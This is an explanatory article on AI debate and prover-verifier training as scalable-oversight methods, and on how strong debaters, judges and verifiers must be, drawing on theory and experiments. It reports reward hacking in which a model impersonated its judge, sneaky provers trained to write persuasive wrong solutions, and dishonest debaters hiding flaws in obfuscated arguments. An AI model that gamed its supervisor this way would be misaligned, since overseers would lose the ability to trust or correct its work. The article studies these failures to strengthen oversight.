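# How Strong Each Party Must Be in AI Debate and Prover–Verifier Training

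## What are the two training games, and which gaps in strength do they contain?

Debate and prover–verifier training both train an AI system under a supervisor weaker than the system. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, and each earns reward when the judge rules in its favor. In prover–verifier training, also known as checkability training, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions, a weaker model (the verifier) learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the two take turns being trained. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably check without help.

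Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This supervisor must be able to recognise good work, even if it can't do the work itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate from tasks that a person can only judge, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, a person can do neither, because a wrong answer may contain a flaw too subtle to find. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a person shown only the few faulty lines could quickly confirm the fault.

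When a supervisor cannot tell good work from bad, a model trained on its scores can engage in reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the supervisor's errors instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's verdict as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Debate and prover–verifier training both address this problem by having one party look for errors. In debate, an opponent points out errors in an answer, while in prover–verifier training, an adversary exposes the verifier's errors so that retraining can remove them.

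### One round of debate

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem short enough to follow through both games. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? Shawna is 9, so he is 45. A supervisor needs no help with this problem, but the players make the same moves on a hard one.

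Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In a common later form, one debater (the proposer) gives a solution and the other (the critic) assesses or attacks it.

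Kenton and colleagues train with this second form. The proposer reads the problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution. Suppose it writes that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The critic, which sees the problem and the visible solution but not the private reasoning, replies that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. No one uses an answer key during the round. They draw eight verdicts from the judge and average them. If two of the eight favour the proposer, it receives r = 0.25 and the critic receives 1 − r = 0.75. A longer version lets the proposer rebut the critique before the verdict.

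This critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even a correct one, so it would still have had an incentive to find fault if the proposer had written 45. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser rule, under which the critic may agree or disagree and both parties can win. Under either rule, the method depends on the truthful side having the easier job. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, although an analogy with complexity theory gives them some grounds for hope.

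Debaters usually train through self-play, in which one model, or copies of it, learns both opposing roles. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a single model plays proposer and critic under different prompts, and roughly half of each training batch goes to each role.

### One round of prover–verifier training

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a prover that solves many grade-school maths problems and makes ordinary mistakes on others. Each training round has two phases.

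The verifier trains first. It receives a problem and a proposed solution, and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training set contains equal numbers of both, labeled by a program that compares each solution's final answer with the known one.

Then the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains. The prover receives a problem and a role, helpful or sneaky, with equal probability. In both roles it earns reward for a solution that the verifier scores highly, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. In the helpful role, it might write that Shawna is 9 and her father 45, in steps that a small model can follow. OpenAI published a sneaky solution from the first round that sets out every step properly and then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. One from the third round has correct arithmetic but reaches 75 through the misreading in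 the debate above.

The new prover's solutions, including the deceptive ones, are added to the verifier's training set for the next round, so the verifier learns to reject tricks that fooled it before. According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the mixture of solutions in the verifier's training set changes. The verifier therefore improves because its training data is better, while its size stays the same.

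The aim is legibility, which is how reliably a reader can tell from reading a solution whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues make part of this idea precise with two properties. In their definitions, π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1. The function c(x, z) equals 1 if the final answer in z matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and H is the family of models to which the prover belongs.

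- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1. The helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover in the family can produce.

Soundness is therefore relative to an opponent. A verifier that is sound against provers of one size and training method may fail against stronger ones, and the definition makes no promise about those. It also inherits a weakness from c, which looks only at the final answer: a solution that reaches 45 by faulty reasoning counts as correct. (The judge in Kenton and colleagues' debates also rules on the final answer alone.)

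Kirchner and colleagues prove that the two properties hold exactly when the players are in equilibrium in a version of the game where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then gives its best response. The proof assumes that H contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models can represent only some of these mappings, their answers are partly random, and no theorem guarantees that training will find the equilibrium. The experiments therefore test for approximate versions of the two properties: a helpful prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that seldom accepts incorrect solutions from adversaries with limited training.

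### The gaps

Five pairs of parties matter, two in debate and three in prover–verifier training.

| Game | Parties | Relation that the design relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Debater and judge | The debaters can find things the judge would miss, and the judge can follow them once they are on the table |
| Debate | Debater and debater | Each can find and answer the other's errors |
| Prover–verifier | Prover and verifier | The verifier could not produce the solution alone but can check a clear one |
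| Prover–verifier | Helpful and sneaky prover | The sneaky prover is strong enough to expose the verifier's errors |
| Prover–verifier | Verifier and human reader | What the small verifier can check, a person can check too |

In self-play, the two debaters have the same weights but can still differ in strength, because proposing a solution and attacking one are different tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. The same holds for the helpful and sneaky provers, which Kirchner and colleagues also build from one model with two prompts. To be reliably wrong, the sneaky prover must in effect find the right answer so that it can avoid it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a variant that removes this requirement by giving the sneaky side the true answer.

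The gap between verifier and human reader exists because the small verifier stands in for the human. Kirchner and colleagues want solutions that people can check, but they train against a small model because it is cheaper than human labour and they can vary its size. Debate has a similar gap whenever a model replaces a person as judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of judge debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human judges became more accurate after reading the debates, while most of the weaker models showed no comparable gain. Results with a model judge are therefore weak evidence of how a human judge would perform.

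### Structural differences

A debate judge sees arguments from both sides, while a verifier sees one solution and no objections to it. If a solution gives the answer 75 because it has 3 × 5 where it should have 3 × 3, the verifier must find the error by itself, whereas the judge can check the line the critic named. Kirchner and colleagues therefore place their set-up closer to consultancy, the baseline in debate research in which a single AI argues for an answer before the judge. The experimenters may assign the answer, as Carro and colleagues do, in which case the consultant must sometimes defend a false one. In open consultancy, which Elasky and colleagues use, the AI argues for the answer it produced. This is a fairer baseline because it differs from debate only in lacking a critic.

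The games also often differ in whether the supervisor learns during training. The verifier retrains every round on problems with known answers, so it can unlearn its errors. But the method needs those answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less relevant where they are too hard or expensive to collect. A debate judge is often frozen, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, which use the true answers only to measure the results. Debate can therefore run on questions that nobody has answered, but a frozen judge keeps its errors throughout training, and only the opponent can stop a debater who has found those errors from exploiting them. Kenton and colleagues check for such exploitation with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. They count a falling coefficient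 as reward hacking.

The sneaky prover is not used after training. Users read the helpful prover's solutions unaided, so the sneaky prover's strength matters only through its effect on the verifier during training and, through the verifier, on the helpful prover. A critic, however, can remain in use. Irving and colleagues thought the debate could stop after the opening answers once the system was in use, though agents might simulate debates to strengthen those answers. Elasky and colleagues do no training. Their critic examines each answer when it is judged, so its ability at that moment directly affects the verdict.

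### Ways of measuring strength

Researchers mean several different things by "stronger", and the choice can reverse the order of two parties.

Kirchner and colleagues measure strength by training compute, the amount of calculation spent on producing a model. Their main prover and verifier both come from the GPT-4 family and differ by about three orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Compute is a convenient measure because experimenters can choose the size of the gap within a model family, but it reflects a model's potential more than its current skill. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge is the smaller model, yet it solves about 66% of the problems unaided. The larger model, which plays the debaters, starts training slightly below that level and later overtakes it. The debaters are therefore larger than the judge throughout, but at first less accurate when working unaided.

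Unaided accuracy measures how well a model produces answers, but a judge has to assess them. Elasky and colleagues measure this skill separately, as macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", an F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of such cases the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so a judge that approves everything does badly. On competitive programming problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B solves 67.7% and the smaller gpt-oss-20B solves 59.0%. Yet when both classify proposed answers, the larger model as critic does slightly worse than the smaller one as judge. Qwen3.5-35B solves 65.2% and Qwen3-4B solves 52.0%, but the larger model's lead at classifying is only 0.7 percentage points. In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them. Checking is presumably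 easier for the weaker model too, which would explain how a clear lead in solving can disappear in classifying.

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, measure strength by wins. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rate an overseer (E_G) and its adversary (E_H) so that the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

At equal Elo ratings, each side wins half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in a particular game from its general rating, which represents broad competence. In their debates on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge's game rating rises with its general rating, but the debaters' game rating does not change. Two debaters with very different general ratings can therefore debate equally well, and a general Elo gap between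 debater and judge does not produce an equal gap in their game ratings.

Some experiments create a knowledge gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, or can see only in quotations. The debaters and judge can then be copies of the same model that differ only in what they know. Shah and colleagues point out that this does not weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a future gap between people and AI systems will probably include reasoning and persuasiveness as well. Using a weaker model as the judge captures more of that gap, but the model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Carro and colleagues still chose a weaker model. They ranked debaters and judges by public benchmarks because these cover a broader notion of capability than any single handicap, though they concede that the measure is limited.

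## How evenly matched must the two debaters be?

The theoretical case for debate assumes two debaters who never make a mistake. Irving and colleagues based it on complexity theory, the study of how much computing time and memory different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They allowed the debaters "arbitrary computational power" and asked which questions such a judge could decide.

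### The PSPACE argument

Working alone, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If one AI hands the judge a piece of evidence to check, the judge reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. An opponent extends the range again. Suppose Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge runs a check H on the question q and both statements. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

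∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some statement x survives every possible reply y. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

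Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. Go with a limit on the number of moves can be drawn as a tree, where the root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each leaf is a finished game that a novice can score. Whether Alice can force a win depends on the whole tree, which is far too large to read. The scores at the leaves determine the value of every position above them. A position where Alice moves is winning for her if at least one branch leads to a position that is winning for her, and a position where Bob moves is winning for her only if every branch does. Two perfect players follow a single path down the tree, and whoever wins at the leaf was already winning at the root, so the judge can learn the value of the whole tree by reading that one path.

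This argument needs both players to be perfect. In any given debate, only the player on the truthful side has to be, but nobody knows beforehand which player that is. If Alice's claim is true, she has a winning move at each of her turns, but the judge will reject the claim if she doesn't find it. If her claim is false, Bob has a refutation, but the judge will accept the claim if he doesn't find it.

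An example from Irving and colleagues shows how much this can demand. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge's work is trivial, but the debaters must know the true counts, and for n-bit numbers the best known algorithm takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach the whole class.

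### A claim with 1,024 parts

Real debaters make mistakes, and those mistakes can add up over a debate. Suppose a proposer's claim rests on 1,024 leaf claims, all of which must hold, and one of them is false. The judge has time to check only one leaf. The proposer splits the claim into two halves of 512, the critic picks the half it thinks contains the flaw, and they repeat this until one leaf is left, which takes ten splits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

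If a critic picks the flawed half with probability p at each of ten splits, and its errors are independent, it reaches the false leaf with probability p¹⁰. The last column gives the probability for twenty splits, which are enough for about a million leaves.

| Critic's accuracy at each split | Reaches the flaw in 10 splits | Reaches the flaw in 20 splits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
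| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A critic who seems good at any single step can thus do poorly over a whole debate. A lying proposer gets away with it about 65% of the time against the 90% critic.

A lying proposer still wins less often here than an honest one, because an honest proposer who can defend every step always wins. This is true even if the critic guesses, but the honest proposer's advantage then shrinks to 1 in 1,024. The critic would catch the lie in only about one of every thousand training debates, so the incentive to be honest would be too weak to learn from.

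The proposer's strength matters too, since an honest proposer must get every intermediate step right. If the proposer in the prime-counting debate gives the correct total but miscounts the lower half, its count for the upper half will be wrong in the opposite direction. The critic can then pursue an error in either half.

### When equal debaters both miss the flaw

The table uses accuracy at each split to measure the critic's ability, but accuracy also depends on the argument, which a dishonest proposer can choose.

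*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

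In their simplest example, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a very large number of the kind cryptographers use, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, and cites a fast test for primality and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but to say reliably which one, the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048, a problem with no known efficient solution. The dishonest debater can't factor it either, but doesn't need to in order to make the argument.

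The dishonest debater can also reverse the complaint by claiming that the proof of the primality test must contain an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. In the table's terms, the critic's accuracy has dropped to 50% per split, even though it is as able as its opponent.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that it has none. In their physics examples, the honest debater had no comparable evidence to point to. There, a dishonest debater can pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. After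 enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false premises to support almost anything. Honest arguments on the same questions looked much like the dishonest ones. Two that Barnes and Christiano expanded less than halfway already had around 30 claims each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side.

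This evidence consists of worked examples by people who set out to find weaknesses. They show that such arguments exist outside cryptography, but not how often trained models would discover them. Still, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) names the problem as the primary way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a full examination would give.

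The critic therefore needs more than equal strength or a modest lead, because finding the flaw may take exponentially more work than hiding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources. In complexity terms, the guarantee falls from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check a written proof.

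### When a weaker honest debater can win

For tasks inside that smaller class, the honest debater does not need to be as strong as its opponent. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater running in polynomial time wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently.

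The simplest version concerns a computation of T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. One debater writes out every step. The other names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the writer is honest, there is no wrong step to name, so even the most capable opponent loses. If the writer is dishonest, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the computation. For the 1,024-leaf claim, the proposer would have to write out all the leaves, and the critic would read them until it reached the false one. Obfuscation doesn't work here because it depends on steps that nobody has written down.

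In this version, the honest debater's running time is O(T log T). The judge's running time is O(l log T), where l is the length of a question put to a person. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. These guarantees depend on several conditions.

- A written argument of polynomial length must exist, and a person with enough time must be able to check all of it.
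- The players must be able to cross-examine, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. Inconsistent answers then expose a lie. With language models, it is enough to remove the earlier messages from a copy's context. A version without cross-examination exists, but the judge's time then grows with the memory that the computation uses.
- The debaters must predict accurately how a person would answer each question in the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may credit AI systems with too much.
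- If people's answers vary, the result must not be too sensitive to them. When the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result may shift by less than Kδ. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements, so the protocol saves work only if K is well below √T.
- If the task requires a solution that is hard to find, the theorem takes the solution as given. It covers the work of defending a solution, and leaves out the work of discovering one.

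When answers vary, the honest side wins a single debate with probability at least 3/5 rather than with certainty, and a majority vote over repeated debates raises that probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater works through a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The debater excludes a study, stating a 75% probability that a person would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters judge whether the study has such a flaw, and the first debater wins if close to three quarters of them see one.

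The strength the honest debater needs therefore depends on the length of the argument, not on the strength of its opponent. But many things an expert knows may have no argument of manageable length. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, using steps the layperson could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the same of very capable AI systems, which may solve problems through computations that leave no transcript a person could verify.

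Some tasks may not need a second debater, in which case there is no opponent to match. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used competing debaters because classic theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when a computation uses a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover methods to some of these computations.

### Prover–estimator debate

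Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the debaters examine only a small part of a large argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that attraction by giving the critic an easier job. The critic no longer has to locate the flaw. It becomes an estimator, which only states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and its opponent, the prover, has to show that these probabilities are wrong. (This prover is a debater, and has nothing to do with the prover in prover–verifier training.)

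A debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if its answer agrees.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the current claim into q subclaims that together settle it.
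3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true.
5. The players compare the result with the probability that the estimator gave the current claim earlier. The prover earns s(m − p)/ρᵏ, where p is that earlier probability, m is 1 if the claim came out true and 0 if false, and s is the prover's call from step 2: 1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
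6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the players return to step 2 with that as the current claim. The number k counts down to 0 as they go, so each round has stakes ρ times higher than the one before.
7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that verdict takes the place of m.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. An ordinary critic would have to guess, but the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover then picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it soon becomes negligible, and the estimator wins even though neither player can find the flaw.

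A dishonest estimator could exploit the same caution against a true argument by slightly understating the probability of each subclaim, so that the small errors add up to the rejection of a correct conclusion. The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's truth value is reversed with probability at most ε, the conclusion is reversed with probability at most ρε. Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so the conclusion is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

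The main theorem has two halves. In the completeness half, the honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be ρ-stable. Its expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, even against an estimator of unlimited strength. In the soundness half, for every prover there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

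P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin of error. A prover that lies more often therefore earns less. This half does not require stability. With an unstable argument, the protocol errs by rejecting true answers, and does not start to accept false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the computation that the honest estimator needs as comparable to its opponent's. In their theorem, the estimator is a circuit that can call on the prover at every step, and its size is at most of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims and n is the length of the question. Complexity theorists would call this modest because it grows polynomially with n when q is fixed, but it could be large in practice. The factor q·2^(3q) alone is 128 for two subclaims and over 160,000 for five. The size given is an upper bound,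 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much computation the estimator needs, but the theorem does not guarantee that an estimator with exactly the prover's resources can compete with the prover.

The theorem also establishes only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs it using the true answers at each step, which are unavailable for the questions debate is meant to settle, so ordinary training would have to find the estimator another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces a near-best response to its current strategy.

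How much the protocol helps depends on the structure of the argument. In the 1,024-leaf claim, both halves must be true at every split, so a small doubt about each half nearly doubles in the conclusion, and ρ is 2. With ten levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/2,048. The theorem separates honest provers from dishonest ones only if η is smaller than that. The factor 1/η² then exceeds four million, so reading all 1,024 leaves would take far less work.

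An argument with some redundancy does much better. If a claim has three true subclaims and any two of them would establish it, ρ is 1.5. Six levels of this give 729 leaves. A critic who picked branches at random would find a single false leaf about once in 729 debates, whereas the signal in prover–estimator debate appears after a number of debates proportional to 1.5⁶, or about 11. The protocol therefore works well for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence but poorly for mathematical proofs. For proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

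The 2025 preprint contained an error in the main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the corrected definition.

### From equilibrium to training

All of these results describe what well-chosen strategies would achieve, and training may not find such strategies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies this difficulty through regret, which is how much less reward a player earns over many rounds than the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned. If both players keep their regret low, their average play approaches a form of equilibrium. But the number of possible statements, N, doubles with every additional bit of length, and even a player that could always compute the best reply to its opponent's past moves may have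 regret that grows with √N. Adding random noise to the past results before computing the reply reduces this dependence to the logarithm of N. However, the paper counts each search for a best reply as a single step, and obfuscated arguments are a problem because that search can be intractable.

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover–estimator debate. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and debated answers to questions about long texts. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts, while the prover learned by reinforcement in every fifth round. The estimator's training departs somewhat from the theory, in which its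 only reward is the prover's loss.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without steadily decreasing. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims became less relevant to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the text.

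The theory assumes a well-calibrated estimator, stable arguments, players who respond well to each other, and reliable verdicts at the end, and Guan and Hou found problems with all four. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small models are only part of the explanation. This claim goes further than their data, because the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 rounds, the debates were shallow, and they themselves list model size and computing power among the limitations. Their abstract mentions strategies that exploit the estimator, but a prover that scarcely changed can't have learned to exploit anything. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the framework. The experiment does give a rough minimum for the debaters' ability, since both must be able to break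 a claim into relevant parts and judge how likely each part is before the balance between them can matter.

### Experiments with unequal debaters

A direct test would keep the judge fixed, set a strong debater against a weak one, and record how often the judge reaches the truth. Few experiments come close to this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements, but the two debaters are evenly matched in each: debaters more capable than the judge, debaters better informed than the judge, and all three parties equal. Carro and colleagues also used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides and varied only the judges. Elasky and colleagues instead changed the gap between critic and judge by replacing their judge with a larger model.

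*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) comes closest, since it does set different debaters against each other. Both read a text that the judge cannot see and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. Each pair debates every question twice, swapping answers, and the average share of wins shows which debater is more persuasive. Averaging removes any advantage from having the easier answer to defend, but it also hides how often the weaker debater wins when it has the true answer, which is the result that would matter most here. The experiment measures the judge's accuracy separately, and only in debates between two copies of the same debater.

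Training can unintentionally create an imbalance between the debaters. In one of Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic easily swayed a weakened judge, and giving the proposer a rebuttal partly offset this. But it is hard to separate the effect of the judge's weakness from that of the critic's persuasiveness in that run.

The theory suggests that the result of a direct test would depend on whether the debaters must write their arguments out in full. If they must, a weaker debater with the true answer should be able to defend it against a much stronger opponent, provided the weaker debater can read and check every step. If they may expand only one branch of a large argument, the weaker debater should start to lose once the argument is too large for it to search, and at some size even an equally strong debater would lose. An experiment could tell these two cases apart by varying both the length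 of the arguments and the gap in strength between the debaters.

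## How far ahead of the judge can the debaters be?

Two evenly matched debaters still need a judge who can tell which is right. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) illustrates the judge's role with a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to see that the reply defeats the objection, but doesn't need to have heard of the expedited service before the debate.

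Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify whatever strengths and weaknesses the judge has. Strong judges could follow arguments they could never have come up with themselves, and check them against each other and against known facts. Judges with a bias might correct it once a debater points it out. But judges who happily accept statements that reinforce their bias reward debaters for making them, and the best debater could then be a malicious one. If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this threshold model "only intuition".

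A threshold could arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose a debate turns on 11 separate points, the judge rules correctly on each with probability 60%, and whoever wins more points wins the debate. The truthful side then wins about 75% of the time, and with 101 points it wins about 98%. If the judge is right on only 40% of points, the truthful side's chances fall to about 25% and 2%. In real debates, the debaters choose the points, so a judge who is right on most subjects may still fail if one debater keeps returning to a subject the judge gets wrong.

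Most experiments on this question have used debaters that do not learn from the verdicts, either people or language models whose most persuasive arguments the researchers select. Training debaters against a judge adds the risk that they will learn that judge's particular errors.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first experiments with human debaters and judges used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made the judges significantly more accurate.

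*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used human debaters and judges and questions from QuALITY, but found that debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists the three differences that Michael and colleagues thought were responsible. The debates were longer and ended only when the judge chose, the judge could question the debaters, and the judge could not read the story at all. The last change widened the gap between debaters and judge, which may have helped because a judge who can read the story has less to gain from people who quote it.

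*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, replaced the human debaters with language models. In each debate, two models read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it over three rounds. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the transcript. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

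To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model, which like the judge lacked the story, pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They compared debate with consultancy, where the assigned answer was wrong half the time. They limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words to keep the amount of reading equal.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
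|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

The figure for people who read the story comes from QuALITY. With language models as judges, debate closed about three fifths of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Human judges did better than model judges under every arrangement, but they were carefully selected. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained and tested them, and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well. If debate only works when the judge is above some level of ability, this selection probably removed some people who were below it.

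To measure what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues also built 20 debaters from four language models and ran a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Each debater received separate Elo ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive ones. In later debates between copies of the same model, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

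In consultancy, by contrast, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. A stronger speaker therefore helped the judge only when an equally strong opponent could reply.

### Why a missing text is easier to supply than missing skill

The judge's only disadvantage in these experiments is that it knows less than the debaters. Suppose one debater claims that a character never left the ship, and the other quotes a sentence in which the character steps ashore. The judge only needs to understand the sentence, because the program has verified that it is authentic. Once the judge has read it, the judge and the debaters know the same thing about that point.

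A gap in reasoning is harder to close. Suppose a judge who must decide whether a computer program is correct has all the code but can't see that it fails when a list is empty. If the critic points to the faulty line, the judge still has to work out whether the objection is sound, and a false objection to a correct line may look just as convincing. No tool like the quotation checker certifies that an inference is valid. The critic can help by turning a difficult search into an easy check, for example by giving one input on which the program fails, but the judge must still correctly trace what the program does with that input.

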